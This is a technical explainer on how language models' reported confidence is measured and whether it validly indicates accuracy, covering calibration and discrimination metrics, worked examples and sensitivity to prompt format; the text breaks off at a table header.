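# When a Language Model's Reported Confidence Is a Valid Indicator of Its Performance

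## What is reported confidence, and how is it compared with performance?

People now ask large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, questions in medicine, law, education and most other fields. Some of the answers are wrong, and wrong answers tend to read as fluently as right ones. Reported confidence is a number that accompanies an answer and is supposed to give the chance that the answer is correct. It comes in two forms. Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "80%", when a user asks how sure it is. Token confidence is a score that a developer computes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

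If a model's confidence scores were dependable, a clinic could pass the doubtful answers to a doctor and act on the rest. To check this, researchers need a set of questions, a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether each answer is correct. The share of correct answers is the model's accuracy, and it depends on the grading rule. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) counts an answer as correct if it matches a reference answer, contains it or is contained in it. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference. A lenient rule counts some answers as correct that a strict rule would count as wrong, so confidence scores that look too high under a strict rule may look about right under a lenient one.

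### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For token k with logit zₖ,

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The logits are divided by a setting called the temperature before the softmax step. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the most probable token.

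These probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is. In its first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of writing. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that this should push the probabilities of individual tokens toward real frequencies. It does not as directly make the probabilities reflect whether a claim is true. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word follows naturally from the one before. Most chat models are later trained on people's preferences between answers, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tian and colleagues note that this encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answer, regardless of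 the relative frequency of the alternatives.

### How researchers obtain a confidence score

Obtaining a model's stated confidence requires only a confidence request, the part of the prompt that asks for it. Researchers may request the answer and a probability together, or request the probability in a second turn, after the model has answered. Some open a separate chat, paste in the question and the answer, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The model can also reply with a phrase such as "almost certain", which researchers then have to convert to a number. Tian and colleagues did this using a survey of 123 people. However, readers do not agree closely on what such phrases mean. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), English speakers marked the range of confidence that an expression conveyed, and the average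 range was 23 percentage points wide.

When a language model states that it is "90%" confident, it generates those digits the same way it generates any other text. No built-in measure of confidence supplies the number.

Token confidence is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The score can be either the raw probability of that letter or its share of the probability on all valid letters. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to "B", 0.20 to the other letters together and 0.20 to tokens that are not options. The raw score for "B" is 0.60, but its share is 0.75. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both versions, and cautions that both use only the first token, so neither measures confidence in the final answer when a model writes out its reasoning first.

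For longer answers, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the text before it. The product shrinks as the answer grows. Researchers therefore often use length normalization, which replaces the product with the geometric mean. For an answer of m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the formula as

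token confidence = exp[(1/m) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ]

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71.

Length normalization does not account for the different ways an answer can be worded. "Washington" and "George Washington" may both be correct, and the model divides its probability between them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, observe that when a claim has many possible paraphrases, each can have a low probability, however certain the claim itself is. Consistent with this, Kapoor and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen letter in multiple-choice tests became a better predictor of correctness as models improved, while the length-normalized score for free-form answers was generally a poor one.

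P(True) gets around much of this by changing the question. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two replies:

P(True) = p("true") / [p("true") + p("false")]

The name P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The measure depends only on the two tokens that stand for true and false, no matter how many ways the answer itself could be phrased.

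Sampling agreement measures confidence without needing probabilities. The researcher asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero and calculates the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten replies match, the score is 0.7. Sentences are harder to match than numbers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one variant, semantic entropy, groups the replies by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Each extra reply takes more compute, and the score depends on the sampling settings. Kapoor and colleagues note that at a temperature of zero the model gives the same answer every time, so agreement is always perfect and useless as a measure of confidence.

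Another measure of confidence comes from a classifier that researchers must train on the model's internal states. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. Researchers collect these lists for many questions, grade the model's answers and train a second, usually small, network to predict the grades from the numbers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a version that predicts, before the model answers, whether it will be correct, and named the output P(IK), for "I know". The training target for each question was the fraction of 30 sampled answers that were correct. Kapoor and colleagues found that a thousand graded examples were enough to outperform prompting methods, provided that the training could also adjust the model itself. They also found that a capable model can learn to predict whether other models' answers are correct, so success at this task doesn't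 prove that a model has self-knowledge.

Which signal a researcher can use often depends on the access it requires, since many companies sell access only to a model's text. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of models that also take images, sorts confidence methods by the access they require.

| Signal | Source of the number | Access needed | Training on graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's written reply | Text | No |
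| Token confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | No |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" for a proposed answer | Token probabilities | No |
| Sampling agreement | Share of repeated answers that match | Text, over several runs | No |
| Classifier | Internal states | The model's internals | Yes |

### Ten answers and two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. Model A reports a confidence of 0.60 for every answer. Model B reports 0.99 for each of its six correct answers and 0.90 for each of its four wrong ones. Which model reports its confidence better?

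One standard is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be correct, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1

No finite test can check this at every value of c. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, weighted by the number of answers:

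ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, n is the total number of answers, and accₖ and confₖ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. All of Model B's answers fall into the top bin, from 0.9 to 1.0. Their average confidence is 0.954 and their accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.354.

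That last figure depends on which bin a confidence on the boundary falls into. Guo and colleagues include each bin's upper edge but not its lower one, so a confidence of exactly 0.90 falls into the next bin down, which raises Model B's ECE to 0.366. Other researchers, including Kadavath and colleagues, put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Published ECE values are therefore not always comparable in the finer digits.

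Model A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't show which four answers to distrust. This happens with real models too. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but because its confidence never varied, it could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

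Separating errors from correct answers is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, as a confidence threshold falls from 1 to 0, what share of the correct answers and what share of the wrong ones clear it. The area has a simpler reading as a count. Pair every correct answer with every wrong one. Then

AUROC = (pairs where the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

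*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives the same half credit for ties. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. All 24 are ties for Model A, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. Model B gives the correct answer higher confidence in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so Model B would still score 1 if it gave 0.02 to correct answers and 0.01 to wrong ones.

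A confidence score can also achieve a high AUROC by reflecting only how difficult each question is. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A score based only on question difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. A user could use such a score to identify questions that are likely to be answered incorrectly, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

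The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Model A scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. Model B scores (6 × 0.01² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10, or about 0.324, and nearly all of that comes from its four wrong answers.

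If an answer has a true chance q of being correct, the expected Brier penalty for reporting confidence c is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when c equals q, so reporting a higher or lower confidence increases the expected penalty. Some reward schemes for training models use the Brier score for that reason.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out how to split the score into three parts, following a result that Murphy published in 1973:

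Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (confₖ − accₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (accₖ − acc)²

uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

In these formulas, each group k contains answers with the same confidence, and acc is the overall accuracy. Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, so lower values are better. Resolution is a credit for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on acc, so confidence scores don't affect it.

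| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.954 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.354 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.324 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.324 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Model B has the largest possible resolution, which cancels the uncertainty term in its Brier score, but its poor calibration adds more to the score than the resolution removes. Siegert calls a forecast useful if its Brier score is below the uncertainty term, which is the score a forecaster would get by always reporting the overall accuracy, as Model A does. Model B fails this test and scores worse than Model A, even though only Model B's reported confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its errors.

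Ranking Model B below Model A seems harsh because Model B's fault is easy to repair. Anyone who had graded a few of its answers could replace 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0, which would lower its Brier score on these ten answers to 0, though the rule would also have to work on new questions. No such rule can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because it reports 0.60 for all ten. But Model A is better for estimating how many of the ten answers are wrong. Its confidence implies four errors, which is the correct number, while Model B's implies about half an error.

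Coarse bins can hide how well a model ranks its answers. If all of Model B's answers go in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, the calculation treats them as one group and gives a resolution of zero, even though the model ranks its answers perfectly. The three parts then add up to 0.365 instead of 0.324. Siegert warns of such discrepancies whenever a bin mixes different confidence values.

### Early results, 2022 to 2023

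The practice of asking language models for their confidence developed through four studies over little more than a year. They tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures can't be used to judge current systems. The studies still matter because later work adopted their methods and because their findings conflicted.

Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic problems. They trained it on about 10,000 additions and subtractions, with GPT-3's average accuracy on problems of the same type as the target. They then tested it on new kinds of problem and compared Brier scores, where lower is better. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, stated confidence scored 0.220, better than token confidence (0.374) and a constant guess (0.341). On multiplication and division, token confidence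 did best at 0.104, and stated confidence (0.155) was no better than a constant guess (0.153).

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt displayed lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. P(True) stayed near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and became reasonably calibrated when it contained twenty. After training on quiz questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on further quiz questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. The team also looked briefly at models trained with human feedback, whose token probabilities appeared badly calibrated until raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them.

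That weakness led Tian and colleagues to compare stated confidence with what they called the model's conditional probabilities. Most of the companies did not disclose token probabilities, so the team estimated them from the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence usually had a lower ECE than sampling agreement. For GPT-3.5 on quiz questions, the ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for agreement. On science questions the gap was small, 0.234 against 0.256, but asking the model for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 0.065. There were exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude 1, which did worse on science questions with a single stated guess than with sampling.

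Within weeks, Xiong and colleagues reached a less favourable view of stated confidence. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, regardless of accuracy. Averaged over eight sets of questions, ECE fell from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, but even GPT-4 had an AUROC of only 0.627. For GPT-3.5 on five sets of questions, measuring confidence by the agreement among five sampled answers raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730 and lowered the average ECE from 0.250 to 0.187.

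The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. The stated confidence in that last comparison came from a prompt that asked for one answer after step-by-step reasoning. When Xiong and colleagues asked for several guesses instead, as Tian and colleagues had favoured, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.178, slightly better than sampling agreement. Agreement still had the higher AUROC, 0.730 to 0.652, but most of that lead came from the school mathematics problems. Over the other four sets, agreement averaged 0.681 and stated confidence 0.669. Tian and colleagues used only factual questions and put most weight on calibration, so their claim about ECE and the other team's claim about AUROC can both be true.

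Later comparisons have not settled which confidence measure is best either. Terranova and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in seven languages and found that token confidence was the best calibrated, followed by sampling agreement, verbal hedges, and then stated numbers. Kim and Kang have since shown that the best measure can change with the measurement protocol even when the answers stay the same.

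## What would make confidence a valid indicator, and why be cautious?

The best confidence measure depends on its use. A clinic that wants doctors to recheck a model's least certain answers needs a different measure from an evaluator who wants to know which of two models makes fewer mistakes. Psychologists and educational testers call this the problem of validity.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity is a property of the meaning people give to test scores, not of the test itself. For example, if a test of subject knowledge has difficult reading passages, poor readers get low scores that misrepresent what they know. But someone could reasonably use the same scores to predict success in work that requires both reading and knowledge of the subject.

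Testers call the attribute they want to measure the construct, and Messick names two main threats to measuring it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when the scores also reflect something else, such as question format. For reported confidence, the construct is the chance that an answer is correct. A score underrepresents it if it reflects how hard the question is but does not depend on the answer given. If the score goes up because the user asked for a number out of 10 instead of a percentage, it contains irrelevant variance.

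*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes the measurement theorist Michael Kane's view of validation as an argument with several steps. For a clinic's chatbot, the developer might first read "80%" in a reply and record 0.80. She then assumes that the model would report similar confidence on similar test questions, and that the link between confidence and correctness will also hold for real patients' questions. Finally, she decides that 0.80 is high enough to skip the doctor. If any step fails, the decision is no longer justified.

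AI researchers have applied this theory to benchmarks, the question sets they use to score models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that construct validity is especially important for abstract abilities such as reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks as evidence that many lack construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (scores agree with other measures of the same thing) and discriminant validity (scores don't also track measures of different things). Confidence needs both kinds of evidence. An AUROC or ECE from a single prompt shows how well confidence agrees with correctness, but not whether confidence also changes with the prompt's wording.

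### Three uses and what they require

The least demanding use of reported confidence is to rank one model's answers so that people can check the doubtful ones. This requires discrimination but not calibration, since only the order of the scores matters.

The order in which confidence ranks inputs depends on how the developer computes the score. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that sorts images into three classes. It assigns the classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for one image and 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 for another. The choice of score doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but it changes which image ranks higher. The first ranks higher if the score is the highest probability, while the second ranks higher if the score is the gap between the top two probabilities, which is 0.21 for the first image and 0.32 for the second.

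Reading the score as a probability of being correct is more demanding and requires calibration, because decisions now depend on the number itself. Suppose a wrong answer costs a clinic 20 times as much as having a doctor check it. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 20, so the clinic should check every answer with confidence below 0.95. If answers at 0.95 are correct only 80% of the time, each unchecked one costs as much as four checks on average.

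The calibration must also hold for the questions being asked. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that models calibrated on one set of data are generally not calibrated on new kinds of data. Good overall calibration can also hide errors for particular groups. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) addresses this problem in medical images, where some classes are rare, by adjusting confidence separately for each class.

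The last use is to compare models or prompts by their average confidence, without grading any answers. If a score is calibrated for a set of questions, its average equals the accuracy on that set. Otherwise, average confidence is accuracy plus some amount of overconfidence, which may be negative. For two models X and Y,

difference in confidence = difference in accuracy + difference in overconfidence

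So the difference in confidence equals the difference in accuracy only if both models are overconfident by the same amount. There is little reason to expect this. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) considers two models that behave identically except that one is right more often. Both have an average confidence of μ₁ when correct and μ₀ when wrong. A model with accuracy a then has an average confidence of aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀, which gives

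difference in confidence = (a_X − a_Y) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

Suppose that models X and Y both report an average confidence of 0.90 when correct and 0.80 when wrong, and that X is right 80% of the time and Y 60%. Their overall average confidence is then 0.88 for X and 0.86 for Y. The 20-point accuracy gap becomes a 2-point confidence gap, and a prompt that raised Y's confidence by 3 points would put the worse model ahead. If confidence were the same for right and wrong answers, the confidence gap would disappear.

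*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found something close to that when it tested whether six frontier models could guess an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. Yet average confidence differed greatly and reliably from model to model, so stated confidence mainly indicated which model had answered.

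Accuracy can be estimated without grading new answers, but only with assumptions about how the new data differ from the old. Garg and colleagues proved that no method works for every possible difference. Suppose doctors tested a diagnostic program at one hospital, and at a second hospital more of the scans appear to show disease. The disease may be more common there, or the patients may differ in some other way that changes how their scans look. No one can tell which from the scans alone, and the two explanations can imply different accuracies.

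Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy on new data by counting high confidence scores instead of averaging them. They choose a threshold so that, on graded data, the share of answers scoring above it equals the accuracy. The share above the same threshold on new data is their estimate. In tests on image and text classifiers, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they also prove that the method must fail on some kinds of data.

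Ranking data sets by a model's accuracy is easier than estimating its accuracy on each one. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025), Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues used language models to predict which of a simpler classifier's answers were wrong in 15 domains. Rankings based on these predictions were more reliable when the classifier's accuracy differed more between domains, and when the predicted errors resembled the real ones. Small differences in accuracy are therefore the hardest to detect this way, and they are often the ones an evaluator wants to detect.

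Grading even a few answers avoids most of these assumptions. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compares accuracy estimates based on 1, 4, 16 and 64 graded examples. The error shrank with more examples for every model tested. Confidence can still make the grading more efficient. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies a design that groups answers by confidence and has people grade a sample from each group. The accuracy estimate comes from the human grades, so poor confidence scores would make it less precise but would not bias it.

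### The argument for caution

The case against treating confidence as a substitute for performance has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reported confidence changes with features of the prompt that leave the correctness of the answer unchanged.
2. A measure that changes while performance stays the same is partly measuring something else.
3. So a difference in reported confidence does not by itself show a difference in performance.

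Xia and colleagues give an extreme example of the first premise. They asked a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters a quiz question about the element with the symbol Ti, and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as asking for only the answer or for the shortest possible answer. The model's answers all meant the same thing, but its stated confidence was 1.00 after five of the instructions and 0.00 after the other five, while P(True) ranged from 0.01 to 0.84. Another such feature is who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer is in the assistant's message or the user's.

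One might object to the second premise that two forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event and both be well calibrated, because one knows more than the other. For example, one might always report the local average, a 60% chance of rain, while the other looks at the sky. Likewise, a model might judge its answers better with one prompt than with another.

If a model's confidence scores are calibrated, their average over a set of answers equals the accuracy of those answers. So if changing the prompt's wording raises the model's average confidence from 0.80 to 0.85 while the answers stay the same, the model must be miscalibrated under at least one of the wordings.

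Confidence may carry a good deal of information about correctness, but anyone who infers better performance from higher confidence needs evidence that nothing else caused the higher confidence.

### What if every score shifts by the same amount?

Much of this change in confidence scores may not affect how well they rank answers. If a new prompt adds five points to every score, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

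*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) provides some support for the idea that confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the prompt format affects it. Naming the options in the prompt lowered the model's confidence by about 3.2 points on average. After adjusting for prompt format and strength of evidence, confidence was still about 5.2 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.873.

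The reply is right about ranking, as long as all the answers come from the same prompt. In the medical study, the effect of the format was more than half as large as the difference between right and wrong answers, so mixing answers from both formats in one list would rank some correct answers below wrong ones. An average shift of 3.2 points also doesn't mean that every score moved by 3.2. The Mistral model's confidence went from 0 to 1 on a single question, which a small constant shift can't explain. Scores near the top of the scale can't all rise by the same amount either. A five-point increase would bring a score of 95% up to 100%, where it would tie with scores that were already 100%.

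A constant shift is a problem for the other two uses because it makes a calibrated score miscalibrated and changes the average that an evaluator would use to compare models. Anyone who knows the size of the shift can subtract it, but measuring it requires graded answers.

### What if accuracy changes too?

Accuracy also depends on how someone words a question. If a new format makes a question harder, a good confidence score should fall.

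*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much small changes can matter even for the strongest models. It has 544 questions on tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or sorting a list. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions, which might differ in names, clause order or image layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

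The researchers then calculated two kinds of accuracy. Single-try accuracy is the usual share of correct answers. Consistent accuracy is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The top five models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, but their consistent accuracy averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points in single-try accuracy (97.8% to 91.2%) and by 29.4 points in consistent accuracy (92.4% to 63.0%).

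On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half came from questions it got right on some runs and wrong on others. Minor differences between related questions could greatly affect how often models answered correctly. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. A sharp drop in a confidence score on that one question would have correctly reflected the difference in performance.

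So when confidence changes with the format, an evaluator has to check whether accuracy changed too. The reply doesn't work in cases like the Mistral example, where neither the answer nor its correctness changed. The benchmark probably also exaggerates how often small changes matter, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

Their results also show that "the chance of being correct" can mean more than one thing. If a model gets a question right on half of its attempts, the right confidence for a single try is 0.5, but the chance of four correct answers in a row is about 0.06. Confidence that is perfectly calibrated for single answers could therefore still mislead someone who needs the model to succeed every time.

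Kelly and colleagues did not collect confidence scores, but they did look for signs of doubt in wrong answers. Counting a model's failure on a question as one case, they found that Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so they say they can't tell whether models hedge more when they are wrong. The percentages therefore don't show that Anthropic's models are better at recognizing their mistakes.

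### Steady scores that ignore the answer

If the trouble is that confidence moves when it shouldn't, an obvious remedy is to choose a measure that stays put. Xia and colleagues show why that isn't enough. They define three properties that a good confidence score should have:

- Robustness: the score stays about the same when the instruction changes but the answer does not.
- Stability: the score stays about the same when the model words the same answer differently.
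- Sensitivity: the score changes when the meaning of the answer changes.

To measure robustness, they take the standard deviation of a question's confidence scores across different instructions, average it over all the questions and subtract the result from 1. They compute stability in the same way from differently worded versions of the same answer. For sensitivity, they sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. They compare the largest group with the smallest:

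sensitivity = average of |D(between groups) − D(within the largest group)|

Here D is the average absolute difference in confidence between pairs of answers. None of the three calculations uses information about which answers are correct.

Their simulation, in which a score based only on question difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, shows why sensitivity is needed. The AUROC follows from simple probability. Let p be the chance of a correct answer to a question, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the confidence score equal p. Correct answers come more often from easy questions, so their scores have density 2p, while the scores of wrong answers have density 2(1 − p). The chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one is

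AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2p × (2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

The score was the same for all ten answers to a question, so it also had perfect stability, but its sensitivity was 0. Even a score that was randomly 0 or 1, with 1 more likely on easier questions, had an AUROC of 0.67.

The researchers then tested ten real confidence methods on 11 models, using 1,000 test items from each of four sets of short factual questions. The models came from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families, and most are well behind the current frontier. The researchers tested GPT-4o with only five of the methods, because the others need more access than OpenAI allows. They left out sampling agreement, which already requires several answers to produce one score.

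The table gives the average results for five of the methods on one set of questions, PopQA. Lower is better for ECE, and higher is better for the other measures. SAPLMA is a classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the answer.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
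| Token confidence | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The pattern was the same on all four sets of questions. Across the ten methods, robustness ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and stability from 0.89 to 1.00, but sensitivity never exceeded 0.28. P(IK) is a real counterpart of the simulated difficulty score, since it is computed from the model's internal state before the model answers. It ranked best overall when the researchers combined all their measures, even though its sensitivity was 0.

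High robustness is only useful if the confidence score also responds to the answer. A program that printed 0.7 after every answer would be perfectly robust and stable. Many real methods seem to be stable partly because they also respond little to the answer. Across methods and models, stability and sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.80, so the more stable scores tended to respond less when the answer changed.

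A clinic that sends difficult questions to a doctor can tolerate low sensitivity, but a program that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest confidence cannot. When Llama-70B was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, P(IK) was 0.90 for both "Convex" and "Concave", so such a program could not use P(IK) to choose the correct answer, "Concave".

The robustness figures also have limits. They are averages, so they can hide large swings on individual questions. They cover only the instructions that left the meaning of the answer unchanged, 64% to 88% of the total depending on the question set. They come from changes to the instruction for answering. When the researchers reworded the confidence request instead, the robustness of stated confidence fell from 0.986 to 0.913.

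High sensitivity can mislead too, because the formula counts a change in confidence in either direction. On the lens question, Llama-70B's stated confidence was 1.00 for "Convex" and 0.00 for "Concave", so its sensitivity was a perfect 1.00 even though it preferred the wrong answer. SAPLMA gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave", although the two answers mean the same thing. Two different answers may also both be wrong, in which case a good confidence score should be low for both. The researchers compared sensitivity with correctness. For P(True), sensitivity averaged 0.35 when one group of answers was right and the other wrong, and 0.23 when both were right or both wrong. For stated confidence, the two averages were nearly equal, at 0.089 and 0.084.

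## How much does the way of asking change the number?

A developer who asks a model for its confidence has to choose the wording of the request, the response scale and the form of the reply. These choices barely affect the scores in some studies, but in others the scores from two formats rank the same answers in almost unrelated orders.

Psychologists meet the same problem with questionnaires. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) separates two kinds of reliability. Test–retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of one prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Low reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the rule for an outcome that researchers measure without error:

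maximum correlation with the outcome = √reliability

A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.63, however strong the true relationship is.

### Numbers, labels and passes

The widest disagreement between formats comes from small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from each of six sets, three of short factual questions and three of mathematics problems, which makes 15,000 pairs of a model and a question. For each pair they requested confidence in three formats:

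- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The researchers decided in advance to call stated confidence stable only if every pair of formats had a rank correlation of at least 0.60, and all three pairs fell far below that. A rank correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

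| Formats compared | Rank correlation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Number and label | +0.126 | 0.60 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 | 0.60 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | +0.247 | 0.60 |

If the number and the label were equally good measures of the same thing, a reliability of 0.126 would limit either one's correlation with correctness to about 0.35. But one format might be good and the other useless, and the correlation between them can't show which one is good.

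Scores clustered near the top of the scale explain part of the result. Of the 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or above, so tiny differences decide the ranking. The answer-or-pass format also limits the rank correlation, because having only two values creates many ties. Even if a model passed on exactly the questions with its lowest numbers, the correlation would stay below about 0.87.

The passes also show a conflict that ties can't explain. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected score is

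p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Answering gains points on average whenever p is above two thirds. At 90% confidence the average gain is 0.7 points, so answering is better than passing. But when the models stated a confidence of 90 or above, they still passed 26.8% of the time (roughly 3,500 cases). If a model is trying to score well, no single probability is consistent with both its stated confidence and its decision to pass.

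Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number, a label or a decision with a penalty. These are quite different tasks, although the paper describes them as "slightly different prompt templates". The 7-billion-parameter base model, which had no instruction training, used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea".

### The lowest ECE with the weakest resolution

The same study compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, not whether an answer would be correct. For stated confidence, they used the labels. The table uses calibrated scores and covers the 842 test questions that had all three signals. Accuracy on these questions was 28%.

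| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
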